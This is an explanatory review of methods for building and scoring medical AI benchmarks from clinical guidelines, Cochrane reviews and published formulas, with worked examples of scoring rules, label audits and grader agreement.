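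The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 mark the sentence where the doctor first uses the recommendation. To test adherence, they cut the conversation just before the doctor's turn that contains the marker. The system under test has to reply to the patient's last message as the doctor would, and the recommendation is the reference for judging the reply. In a second task, called detection, the system reads the whole conversation without the marker and has to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from.

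This method covers far more of medicine than decision trees do, and a conversation is closer to how people use chatbots than a list of options is. The system being tested also has to recognize on its own that a recommendation applies. The drawback is that each recommendation is separated from the rest of its guideline. A panel may put an exception in a footnote, or define "high risk" 30 pages earlier, and the extracted text may include neither. GPT-4o also processed only the first 128,000 tokens (roughly 100,000 words) of a document, so recommendations late in very long guidelines are missing.

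One recommendation that Tan and colleagues use as an example reads, in full, "Give birth at a younger age and breastfeed each child for a longer duration." It comes up in a conversation with a woman worried about breast cancer. Early childbirth and breastfeeding do lower the risk of the disease, but few doctors would tell a patient to have a baby for that reason. The recommendation turns a statement about risk into an instruction, and a system that doesn't give that instruction could lose a point.

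Tan and colleagues checked their pipeline more thoroughly than most designers do. Reviewers compared 1,160 recommendations extracted by GPT-4o with the original documents and judged about 97% at least partly correct. They did not measure how many recommendations GPT-4o missed. In addition, 56 clinicians rated 1,500 of the conversations and judged 99.86% to be at least a partly reasonable setting for the recommendation. But they found only 44% free of clinically questionable content. They rated most of the rest as having minor problems, such as a doctor who omits a risk or an alternative treatment.

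The researchers argue that these problems don't affect the adherence test, because the system never sees the part of the conversation that contains them. This holds for a doctor's poor explanation of a treatment, but is less convincing for the incomplete history-taking that the clinicians also noticed, because history-taking usually comes before the advice. All 56 clinicians held Chinese licenses and read the conversations in Chinese translation, while most of the recommendations came from Canada, Europe, the United States and Australia. The clinicians could judge the medical logic, but were less able to judge whether a conversation fitted local practice.

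Each recommendation is tested in only one conversation. Tan and colleagues point out that a system may follow a recommendation there but not with another patient. A failure still shows at least one situation in which the system goes wrong.

### Adding the studies behind the guideline

A test made only of recommendations shows little about whether a system understands the reasons for them, or how it handles a patient who falls between two of them. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried to test both. The team, from Peking University People's Hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group, is not the one behind the MedCheck checklist. They started with a single guideline, the NCCN's on non-small cell lung cancer, collected the papers it cites, and followed the citations two levels further. They then froze the collection so that every item would rest on a fixed body of evidence.

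Software turned the guideline into two structures. One is a tree of its headings, which keeps each passage in its place. The other is a graph, a network of conditions and treatments joined by links such as "is indicated for" or "must not be given with". The researchers used both to generate questions at four levels of difficulty:

1. Factual questions, such as how soon to re-examine an 8 mm lung nodule in a low-risk patient.
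2. Explanatory questions, such as why a certain kind of nodule is more common in younger Asian women who do not smoke.
3. Decisions about a patient whom the evidence clearly covers, such as a 55-year-old man with a nodule of a given size and a family history of lung cancer.
4. Decisions where the evidence runs out, such as how to manage a similar nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy.

For the two kinds of decision, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the patient cases and then rated how well the collected evidence supported a decision about each one. Cases with full support became level 3 items, and those with partial support became level 4 items. The researchers discarded any case without adequate support.

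A program modelled on a guideline panel then wrote the rubrics. It framed each question by population, intervention, comparator and outcome, and searched guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then trials. If it found too little, it widened the search, for example to a broader population. The rubrics average about 12 criteria for what a good answer contains and about seven for errors. The researchers also rewrote the questions with vague wording, irrelevant details or a false premise, but kept the rubrics the same.

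The published set has 92 items: 39 factual, 29 explanatory, 17 clear decisions and seven uncertain ones. Each uncertain item therefore accounts for about 14 percentage points of the score at that level. Clinicians preferred the generated questions to human-written ones more than half the time.

This method tests more than recall, but the reference answers have less direct support in the guideline as the questions get harder. A critic can check the answer on follow-up of an 8 mm nodule against the guideline, but no panel has made a recommendation for the pregnant patient. A language model inferred that answer from related evidence, so it is closer to an expert opinion than to a guideline. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped create the test and was also one of the models tested. The researchers discarded cases without enough evidence, so the set has none where the right response is that nobody knows.

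### Tying each criterion to a passage

Another way to build items is to have doctors write them and make every claim traceable. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, which 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals built with a team of computer scientists. It has 1,536 items on three levels.

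The lowest level has 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend, with wrong options that include outdated recommendations and advice meant for other patients. For the next level, doctors looked for rules with a defined population, threshold and action, and wrote 852 short cases containing only the facts each rule needs. The remaining 365 items are real laboratory reports with the patient's identity removed, about seven times as long as the short cases. They don't name the patient's problem, and they include results unrelated to it, so a system has to recognise from the numbers that, say, the patient's liver may be scarred before any guideline becomes relevant.

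The doctors broke each expected answer into small criteria, 6,411 in all. They linked each criterion that contains a medical claim to a record of the source document, its year and version, and the exact passage that supports the claim. The record can also include the population, type of sample, laboratory method, unit, threshold and country. These details are needed to interpret a threshold. For example, a fasting blood sugar of 7 is the cut-off for diabetes in millimoles per litre but would be close to fatal in milligrams per decilitre.

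A program compared each criterion with the recorded passage and classified it as verified, lacking sufficient evidence, or based on evidence that did not match the patient. Doctors reviewed every finding, then revised and resubmitted the item until nothing was left to fix. Zhao and colleagues did not accept a citation alone as proof that a recommendation applied to the patient. Under that rule, the item about the 31-year-old woman should fail if it included no information about her partners. The doctors also matched the wording of criteria to the strength of the evidence, so that a finding that only suggests a disease is not described as proving it.

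Recording guideline versions should make a benchmark easier to maintain. When a panel revises a guideline, the designer can find the criteria based on the old passage and check only those. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this with a real revision.

The team drew on about 40,000 reference documents and ranked guidelines and official safety documents first, specialist consensus statements second, and textbooks and approved hospital procedures third. Most of the guidelines and consensus statements are Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an answer based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a system knows Chinese practice, which makes it more useful to a hospital in China than to one in Canada.

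The method also takes a lot of doctors' time. Fourteen clinicians produced about a twentieth as many items as Tan and colleagues' automated pipeline.

### Starting from real patients

In the methods so far, the designer mostly starts with a recommendation and finds or invents a patient to fit it. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) starts with real patients instead. The team, mostly at Microsoft, took the records of 121 American patients with non-small cell lung cancer and asked 13 oncologists to trace each patient's route through the NCCN decision tree. The correct answer is the route and the treatment at the end of it.

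The researchers decided against using the treatment each patient actually received as the reference, although it would have cost nothing, because doctors often have reasons to depart from a guideline, such as the patient's wishes, the drugs available or a hospital's own rules. This avoids a weakness in the comparison of MedQA with hospital records, which used the doctor's note as the reference.

The notes include the clutter that other methods remove, and run to about 55,000 characters per patient. The oncologists found 82 different routes and 48 different final treatments among the 121 patients. They spent an average of 46.5 minutes on each set of notes, which at $500 an hour costs nearly $390 per patient.

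Two oncologists independently traced 11 of the patients through the guideline's decision tree and chose the same final treatment for seven of them, or about 64%. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. If it is near 64%, a system that copied one oncologist perfectly would still get about a third of its answers wrong when graded against another. Both oncologists used the same tree, so their disagreement came from how they read the patients' records.

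Expert labels are expensive, so Unell and colleagues tested six cheaper benchmarks to find one that would rank models the same way. The one they favored uses no expert labels and in effect measures how often a model agrees with itself. They ran each model several times on the same patient's notes. If at least 90% of its answers agreed, the most frequent answer counted as correct. Otherwise, the patient counted as an error.

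Across eight model versions, the ranking on this proxy had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking on the expert benchmark, and the scores typically differed by about eight percentage points. That is a good result for a test that needs no doctor, but it has limits. On final treatment, seven of the eight versions scored within seven points of one another on the expert benchmark, each with a margin of error of several points, so the ranking that the proxy reproduces is uncertain. A model that is always wrong in the same way would also do very well on the proxy, because the proxy does not check whether the model chose the right route among those the guideline gives it.

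Two of the other proxies used invented patients. A model wrote notes for a given route, and the researchers kept the notes if the model could then work out the route from them, or at least pick the correct route from two. One version, which first filled in a structured patient record, ranked models slightly better than the favored proxy, with a correlation of 0.90, but its scores were off by about 43 percentage points. A developer could use it to choose between models but not to estimate how often any of them is right.

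Real records also raise privacy concerns. Unell and colleagues could publish their code and the invented patients but not the real patients' notes, so outsiders can't check the items that give the benchmark its value.

### What a set of recommendations leaves out

All five methods can produce fair items and still give a misleading total score, because the score depends on how many items there are of each kind. In CPGBench, the number of items for each country and specialty depends on what guideline panels published.

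Canada supplies 22.3% of the recommendations, the United Kingdom 21.7%, Germany 19.2%, the United States 13.3% and Australia 11.9%. Canada supplies far more than the United States, despite having about an eighth of its population. Japan supplies 1.8%. These differences come partly from how many guidelines each country's institutions publish and partly from which websites the researchers used. Topics also vary by source, with preventive medicine making up 45% of the World Health Organization's recommendations and internal medicine making up most of Australia's.

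After pediatrics, the specialties with the largest shares are internal medicine (13.5%) and preventive medicine (10.1%). Family medicine has 2.0% and emergency medicine 1.8%, although these doctors treat a great many everyday and urgent problems. The labels exaggerate the gap because a language model assigned each document to one specialty based on its title and publisher. A guideline on high blood pressure may therefore count as internal medicine even though family doctors use it every day. Even so, the shares don't reflect how many patients each specialty treats.

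Decision trees distort the mix of cases too. Li and colleagues listed every route through each tree, so a rare relapse gets questions just as the most common presentation does. Designers also depend heavily on one publisher, the NCCN. MedGUIDE, GAPS and CancerGUIDE are all based on its guidelines, and all three cover only cancer.

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined six public benchmarks of health questions, including HealthBench, none of which was built from guidelines. The researchers, who work at Apple, removed questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. A language model labelled each question by topic, purpose, the patient's age and other features. Two doctors reviewed the labels on a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

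They compared the questions with a national survey of visits to doctors' offices in the United States:

| Reason | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms or problems | 24.2% | 24% |

High blood pressure came up in only 0.7% of the questions and diabetes in 1.3%. About 6% of questions concerned children and 5% people over 65. Guideline-based tests would fill some of these gaps, since guideline panels write a lot about prevention, children and long-term disease.

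The comparison has limits. Rajkomar and colleagues counted a question as being about an older person only if it showed the person's age, which many people don't mention. Visits to a doctor are also not an obvious standard for a chatbot, because people may ask a chatbot about a rash at midnight but ask their doctor about blood pressure tablets. Visits are a much better guide for a tool that doctors will use in a clinic.

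If a designer knows the right mix, correcting the total is simple arithmetic. The score for each group of items is multiplied by that group's share of real decisions, and the results are added:

overall score = (share of group 1 × score on group 1) + (share of group 2 × score on group 2) + …

Suppose a system gives the recommended advice on 80% of prevention items and 40% of items about long-term disease. It would score 70% on a benchmark with three prevention items for every one about long-term disease. In a clinic with the reverse proportions, it would give the recommended advice only 50% of the time. A second system that scored 60% on both kinds of item would rank below the first on the benchmark but give the recommended advice more often in the clinic.

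Weights can also reflect how much harm a mistake would do. Tan and colleagues used a language model to pick out 6,632 recommendations, about a fifth of the total, where a failure to act could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. They instructed the model to treat a recommendation as critical when there was too little context to decide, so the subset probably contains some that are not critical.

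Weighting items cannot correct for decisions that the benchmark leaves out. Tan and colleagues note that guideline panels mostly write about common conditions and routine situations, because rare diseases and complicated cases often lack the evidence for a recommendation. A benchmark built from recommendations therefore misses the patients no recommendation covers. A designer who starts from patient records, as Unell and colleagues did, can count these patients and report the number beside the score.

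## Can published studies serve as the reference instead of guidelines?

Researchers have run trials on many questions that no guideline panel has settled. A benchmark designer can use the published findings of those trials, or of the systematic reviews that combine them, as the correct answers.

Using studies instead of guidelines changes what an item tests. When a panel has made a recommendation, it has already weighed the evidence, and a system has to recognize that the recommendation applies and follow it. Without a recommendation, the system has to read the studies, judge how far to trust each one and combine the results. GAPS, the lung cancer benchmark, partly took this approach by using the studies that one guideline cites.

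Some of this work is arithmetic. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reproduce an example from a review of cholera vaccines. Two trials compared two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo over two years. In one, vaccinated people had 0.24 times the risk of cholera, and in the other 0.55 times. The reviewers gave the trials almost equal weight and averaged the logarithms of the two ratios:

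0.508 × ln 0.24 + 0.492 × ln 0.55 ≈ −1.02, and e^(−1.02) ≈ 0.36

Combined, the trials suggest that the vaccine cuts the risk by about 64%. But they differed so much that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 84%, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. That rating takes judgement, unlike the averaging, which software can do.

### Questions from a single paper

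PubMedQA, from 2019, asks yes/no/maybe questions and takes the reference answer to each from the conclusion of the paper that the question comes from. A model usually gets the abstract without its conclusion and has to infer the answer from the results. This is a reasonable test of reading, but each correct answer is one team's conclusion about its own data and does not combine evidence from several studies.

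Surgeons sometimes leave a drain after removing lymph nodes from the pelvis, to prevent cysts of lymph fluid. Polzak and colleagues used a review that covered two trials of these drains. In one trial, scans showed free fluid in 18% of patients with a drain and 36% without. The other found no significant difference in cysts. The reviewers combined the evidence and concluded that drains made no difference to the rate of cysts in the short term. A benchmark designer who had only the first paper could easily have written a question with the opposite answer.

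### Questions from Cochrane reviews

Most designers who want a more reliable reference use Cochrane reviews. Cochrane is an international non-profit whose volunteers write systematic reviews in a standard format, usually with a GRADE rating for each main finding. For MedREQAL (2024), researchers used a language model to turn these reviews into 2,786 questions. As Polzak and colleagues point out, MedREQAL mainly tests recall, because the system under test does not see the underlying studies.

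Their own benchmark, MedEvidence, supplies the studies. It has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Each question is about how an outcome compares between two treatments, and the possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. Three annotators with graduate training wrote the questions by hand, taking about 20 minutes per question. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers. They also left out reviews with more than 12 studies, so the hardest synthesis tasks are missing.

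Polzak and colleagues ran 24 models. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. These models are now old, so the pattern of errors matters more than the scores. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence. Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". A prompt telling them to consider each study's design and level of evidence did not remove the pattern, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy was nearly 20 points lower with that prompt.

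Models also did better when the studies agreed with the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every study agreed and 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models, unlike experts, lack skepticism about weak studies. These two figures are poor evidence for that, because the researchers decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. If it got the right answer from each study separately, it would probably get it from all of them together.

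The answer categories also leave out how certain the reviewers were. The annotators labelled both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower", although Cochrane authors use "may" to signal low certainty. A model can therefore earn full credit even if it presents a tentative finding as settled.

### Reviews and guidelines in one test

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, combined published reviews and guidelines in one benchmark. They collected 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews, 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association, and 289 guidelines in ordinary prose from US medical societies and insurers. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers. Wang and Chen checked by hand 100 of the question-answer pairs based on Cochrane reviews and found 86 fully consistent with the abstract and six partly so.

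They tested GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on all three sources, but they give separate figures for GPT-5 only on the reviews:

| Source | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews, from memory | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Cochrane reviews, with the right abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Heart association recommendations | 94.0% | not given |
| Guidelines in prose | 56.3% | not given |

(Wang and Chen extrapolated the GPT-5 figure with the abstract from a sample of 500 questions it had previously got wrong.)

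The 94% doesn't show that models know guidelines much better than reviews. For the heart association items, the model read the recommendation and judged whether evidence supported it. Panels mostly publish recommendations they consider supported, so a model that nearly always said yes would probably score well. The Cochrane questions don't contain such a strong hint.

The heart association grades evidence from A, for several randomized trials or a meta-analysis, to C, for limited data or expert opinion. GPT-4o-mini made three errors on recommendations with grade A evidence and 101 on those with grade C. It made 115 of its errors, about three quarters of the total, on recommendations in the weakest positive class. Wang and Chen report counts, not rates, so some of the difference may come from how many recommendations have each grade.

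On the Cochrane questions, GPT-5 was correct on only 37% of those where the answer was "no evidence", and it named the quality of the evidence correctly 38.8% of the time. Accuracy rose from 59% for the least-cited reviews to 79% for those with more than 100 citations. A model that answers from memory seems to recall well-known findings more than it appraises evidence.

### When the system has to find the studies

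A benchmark that supplies the studies leaves out much of a reviewer's work. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) has AI agents search for the studies too. Its 65 questions come from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, too recent for most models to have seen in training. An agent searches two databases of medical papers and writes an answer. A language model then scores the answer with a rubric that covers the direction and size of the effect, the harms, the GRADE rating and whether the wording fits that rating. An agent that cites a paper it never retrieved loses more points than it can earn by getting the direction and size right.

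Four models with publicly available weights averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the Cochrane review itself. They retrieved it in more than four fifths of attempts, so the scores mostly reflect whether they could find a good summary and report it faithfully. The most common fault was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence and was usually too strong.

On 40 of the questions, Gumus also hid the review and blocked everything published after the reviewers' search, and scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. In 43 of the 160 attempts the agent ran out of messages before answering, but even the finished answers averaged about 0.6. The agents almost never produced a combined estimate of the effect. This is the best recent evidence that summarizing a review and conducting one are different abilities. However, the models were not the strongest available, and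 physicians are still checking the rubrics.

Benchmarks with longer tasks draw on more of the literature. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses from the underlying studies. In *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 17 systems wrote full encyclopedia-style entries, with citations, on 50 types of tumour. The reference for each was the matching entry in the World Health Organization's classification of tumours. Liu and colleagues call the WHO entries guidelines, but the entries mainly define and describe diseases and do not recommend care.

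A language model split the WHO entries into 5,133 separate claims, of which 2,203 had a citation, and did the same with each system's report. Three scores follow from this:

- coverage: the share of the WHO's claims that also appear in the report
- search: 60% for the share of the WHO's sources that the system also cited, and 40% for how many sources it cited compared with the WHO
- consistency: among claims with a web link, the share whose source opens and is on the same specific topic

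The best system scored 0.631 overall, a total that also includes a grade for general quality. It had a consistency score of 0.96 but covered only 45% of the WHO's claims. On average, the systems covered 19% of the claims about treatment. The consistency score can overstate how well the sources support the claims, because a source can be on the right topic and still contradict the claim. The coverage score can be too low, because a system gets no credit for a true, well-supported claim that the WHO left out.

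### How far to trust a published conclusion

A systematic review is a safer reference than a single paper, but its conclusion still involves judgement. In one trial that Polzak and colleagues used, pupils and staff who had been near someone with Covid-19 either took daily tests and kept attending school or isolated for ten days. The rate of symptomatic infection was almost the same in both groups, with a ratio of 0.96 and a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.22. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers had judged the effect on infections uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the range was wide. The model was wrong to consider only symptomatic infections, since the question covered all infections. But competent reviewers could disagree about whether a range of 0.75 to 1.22 means "no difference" or "we can't tell", because that depends on how large a difference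 matters.

Gumus found 15 questions out of 65 where the reviewers' wording doesn't match the numbers, such as when the reviewers consider a clear statistical reduction too small to matter to patients. The rubrics accept more than one phrasing for these questions.

Conclusions, like guidelines, also change as new trials appear. In EvidenceAgentBench, 29 questions come from reviews with an earlier version for comparison, and the conclusion had changed for 11 of them. Cochrane authors may be more likely to update a review when new trials could change the answer, so the share for all reviews is probably lower. It is still high enough that a designer should record which version of a review an answer comes from.

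Journals also correct papers and retract those with serious errors or untrustworthy data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a large study linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. It retracted the paper about two weeks later, after the company that held the data refused to let independent reviewers examine them. A benchmark question written from the abstract in those two weeks would have had an unsupported reference answer, and a program that copied the abstract could not have detected the problem.

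A retraction can also affect a review that included the paper, to a degree that depends on the rest of the evidence. If either of the cholera trials were removed, the vaccine would still appear to lower the risk, but the estimated ratio would change from 0.36 to 0.24 or 0.55, depending on which trial was removed. When a conclusion rests on one trial, losing that trial leaves the question unanswered. Designers can guard against this by storing an identifier for every study behind an item, as Polzak and colleagues did, and regularly checking the list against databases that mark retracted papers.

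### A worked case: medical calculators

A published formula seems the safest reference, because anyone who enters the same numbers must get the same result. Doctors use many such formulas, for example to estimate how well the kidneys work or the risk that a patient will return to hospital. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 55 of them. Each item has a patient note from a published case report and a question about, for example, the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function.

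One note describes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The formula for men gives

(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (53 × 48) ÷ (72 × 1.4) ≈ 25.2 mL/min

and any answer within 5% counts as correct. To produce thousands of such answers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 match notes to formulas and GPT-4 extract the values from each note. Scripts they had written then did the calculation. The formulas were published, but the answers also depended on two language models and 55 pieces of code.

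Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test items. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a tool for running code, recalculated each answer without seeing the original. Where at least four agreed, or nearly agreed, their answer became the new label. The new labels differed from the old by more than 5% on 220 items, and the copies found that the score could not be calculated from the note on another 66, for a total of 27.3% of the test. In an earlier check, the same model had reviewed the original answers directly and flagged 26.6% of them.

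Three physicians then answered 50 of the disputed items themselves, one physician per item. They agreed with the original label on 10 and with the new one on 37. If the original labels were right at the same rate across all 286 disputed items, about 22% of the test would have had wrong answers, not 27%. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate leaves out another 160 items on which the copies could not agree.

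The errors came from every stage. In one case GPT-4 seems to have read a hemoglobin value as albumin, a different blood protein. The script for a coma scale counted one value twice. Another item applied a correction meant for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

These mistakes made models look worse than they were. In early 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 items with new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. Part of the gain may come from language models agreeing with one another, since physicians had checked only 50 of the new labels. The labels also matter in training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model that differed only in their training labels. On the 50 items that physicians had worked out, the copy trained on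 the original labels got 38% right, and the copy trained on the new ones got 52%.

Some benchmark items have no single right answer. For example, doctors convert doses of different opioids into an equivalent dose of morphine. For someone taking 70 mg of methadone a day, older US guidance uses a factor of 12, which gives 840 mg, while current guidance uses 4.7, which gives 329 mg. Some states still publish the older factors. Other items use notes that follow a patient for weeks, and the question doesn't specify the day.

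Other audits found different problems. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a clinician re-check every item they thought questionable and removed 108, about a tenth of the test. Wrong labels had hidden some of the models' ability. They also graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately, with a much tighter tolerance than 5%. This exposed mistakes that the lenient scoring had missed, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

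Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared the code for all 55 calculators with the original publications and found more than 20 errors. A misspelled word in one script meant that no patient got any points for liver disease. Krohn-Grimberghe also found that giving a mid-range model the formula with each question raised its accuracy from 52% to 82%. Scores on the original test therefore depended heavily on whether a model had memorized formulas, which doctors look up. If the test is meant to measure clinical reasoning, its scores depended on something outside the construct, in Messick's terms.

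The designers have since released corrected versions, and Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) used one with 1,100 test items in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. Their system looks up each formula, turns it into a program and uses a language model only to extract the values from the note. It got 86.7% right, 24 percentage points more than the best ordinary prompt they tried. Most of its errors came from misreading the notes or from the benchmark's rules about the form of an answer. The system had tested each program on eight training items and revised it when the results did not match, so some of its success may come from learning the benchmark's rules.

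## How is an answer scored against a guideline?

Some scoring rules only check whether the model chose the correct letter on a multiple-choice question, while others add up dozens of weighted criteria. Two benchmarks based on the same recommendation can therefore give the same answer very different scores.

### Matching a key

In MedGUIDE, the cancer benchmark built from decision trees, a program checks whether the system picked the correct option. A correct choice doesn't show how the system reached it, so *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) also uses a language model to compare the system's stated reasoning with the correct route through the tree and score it from 0 to 5.

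A designer can use strict matching without offering a list of options. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. The models fill in a form with named fields, most of which call for a number or a yes or no, and an answer earns credit only if every field matches the key. A model can also decline to answer. The researchers count declined answers separately from confident errors, because a hospital can pass a declined question to a person but may not notice a confident mistake.

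Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses different words. On the 24 items with free-text fields, a program that evened out differences in wording would have changed only 20 of 458 answers marked wrong to correct. The number is small because the designers mostly asked for things that have one correct form, unlike advice to a worried patient.

### One recommendation, one point

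For CPGBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reply 1 if it contained the key content of the recommendation and 0 if it did not.

An answer's score depends much on what the grader accepts as key content, and the instructions to GPT-4o are mostly lenient. If a panel advises against something, a reply that doesn't suggest it counts as following the guideline, even if it never mentions the subject. If the recommendation is abstract, such as improving quality of life, a reply only has to avoid contradicting it. The instructions also soften the item that told women to give birth younger. Their example of a correct reply says that earlier pregnancy and breastfeeding lower the risk of breast cancer but that there is no need to rush.

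This leniency can let vague answers through. One British recommendation is for tebentafusp, a drug for a cancer of the eye. A reply that mentioned only "immunotherapy or targeted treatments" as options received the point, because tebentafusp is an immunotherapy. Another worked example in the instructions, for the recommendation on yearly screening for sexually transmitted infections, credits a reply with mentioning yearly testing and quotes the words "annual check" as evidence, but those words seem to describe the visit the woman had come for.

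### Weighted rubrics

A rubric lets a system earn partial credit. In *Autonomous medical evaluation for guideline adherence of large language models*, Fast, Adams and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly ten weighted scoring elements for each question in AMEGA. In a grading prompt that a later team wrote for AMEGA, the grader answers yes or no for each element, and no if the reply is ambiguous. Each yes earns the element's weight.

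*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) gives an example of a weighted score, with three criteria worth 5, 4 and 3 points. A reply that meets only the first scores 5/12, or about 0.42. The researchers score most decisions this way, but score absolute contraindications (treatments that a patient must never have) as all or nothing.

Chen and colleagues combined both ideas in GAPS, the lung cancer benchmark. They sorted the content of a good answer into three tiers:

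- must have: the decisive recommendation, with its threshold or timing
- should have: the conditions and qualifiers that make it fit the patient
- nice to have: extras such as optional monitoring

They also sorted faults into four tiers by how much harm could follow. Off-topic text costs a little, a factual slip that doesn't change the advice costs more, and an inferior treatment costs more still. A dangerous recommendation, such as a contraindicated drug, sets the whole item to zero. For any other answer, the score is

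(credit earned − penalties) ÷ total credit available

and a negative result counts as zero.

Chen and colleagues give the order of the penalties but not their size, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose the item describes the 58-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 152 over 94. Advising a drug earns 3 points, arranging to see her again within a month earns 2, and advising less salt earns 1. A system advises a drug and less salt but picks a second-choice drug, so it loses 2 points. It scores (3 + 1 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. If it had picked a drug that is dangerous for her, it would have scored 0.

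The tiers show which omissions matter, but they don't work equally well on every item. Some items have no must-have criterion, so a system can earn full marks without giving any content marked as decisive in the rubric. Others list no dangerous error, so the rule that sets an item to zero can never apply to them. The penalty for off-topic text is also debatable, because a program flags any passage that matches nothing in the rubric. A true and useful remark that the rubric's author didn't think of can therefore lose the system points.

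### When one error cancels an item

Zhao and colleagues went further in Med Evidence Bench. Any listed safety error cancels everything the answer earned on that item. Their main measure, the Evidence Trace Score, is

ETS = Σ 1[Eᵢ = 0] × Pᵢ ÷ Σ Dᵢ

where, for each item i, Pᵢ is the points earned for expected content, Dᵢ is the points available, and Eᵢ is the total penalty for safety errors. The term 1[Eᵢ = 0] equals 1 if the answer contains no such error and 0 if it contains any.

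Suppose a model answers two items worth 10 points each. It earns 7 points on the first and 4 on the second, but the second answer contains a safety error, which reduces its points to zero. The model's score is (7 + 0) ÷ 20 = 0.35. Without the safety rule, it would be 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55.

Under the rule, no amount of good advice makes up for a listed error. This is reasonable if the error could kill someone. But besides advice that could cause harm, the list in Med Evidence Bench includes misusing a threshold, treating an untested value as known, and leaving out a required calculation. The doctors gave each error a penalty according to its importance, but the size of the penalty does not affect the score, so an error with a 2-point penalty cancels the item just as one with an 8-point penalty does.

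An error therefore removes all the points the answer would otherwise have earned. A generally good model loses more from the same mistake, because an answer that would have earned 9 points loses all 9, while one that would have earned 1 loses only 1. A dangerous answer also scores the same as a blank one, although a blank answer is much safer for a patient. No points are deducted for an error that the doctors did not foresee.

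Reporting safety separately avoids some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues also publish a safety score, which is one minus the share of possible penalty points that a model incurred. The size of each penalty does count in that score. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends keeping a flag for critical errors separate from the numerical score. Its scorers would also decide which safety points are mandatory before seeing any answers, because they might otherwise be tempted to fit the list to the mistakes they find.

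### Do model graders agree with doctors?

A rubric with thousands of criteria is too much work to apply by hand to every new model, so most designers use a language model as the grader. The accuracy of the scores then depends on how accurately the grader applies the criteria.

Researchers usually check a grader by having people score a sample of the same answers. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two careless graders who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

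kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Tan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of clinicians or postgraduate medical students on 600 answers, from eight models in 75 conversations. Judging by the published shares, GPT-4o and the human scorers agreed on adherence for about 86% of the answers compared, where chance would give 58%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.86 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.67, close to the 0.70 that the researchers calculated from unrounded figures.

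| What the grader judged | Kappa, grader and people | Answers left out | Kappa, two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system recognize the recommendation? | 0.84 | 41% | 0.53 |
| Did it name the right guideline? | 0.62 | 3% | 0.73 |
| Did it follow the recommendation? | 0.70 | 44% | 0.81 |

The third column shows the main weakness of this check. People could give half a point, but GPT-4o could give only 0 or 1, and Tan and colleagues left the half-point answers out of the kappa. For adherence, this removed nearly half the sample, probably the answers that were harder to score. Even on the remaining answers, GPT-4o agreed with people less than two groups of people agreed with each other. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested.

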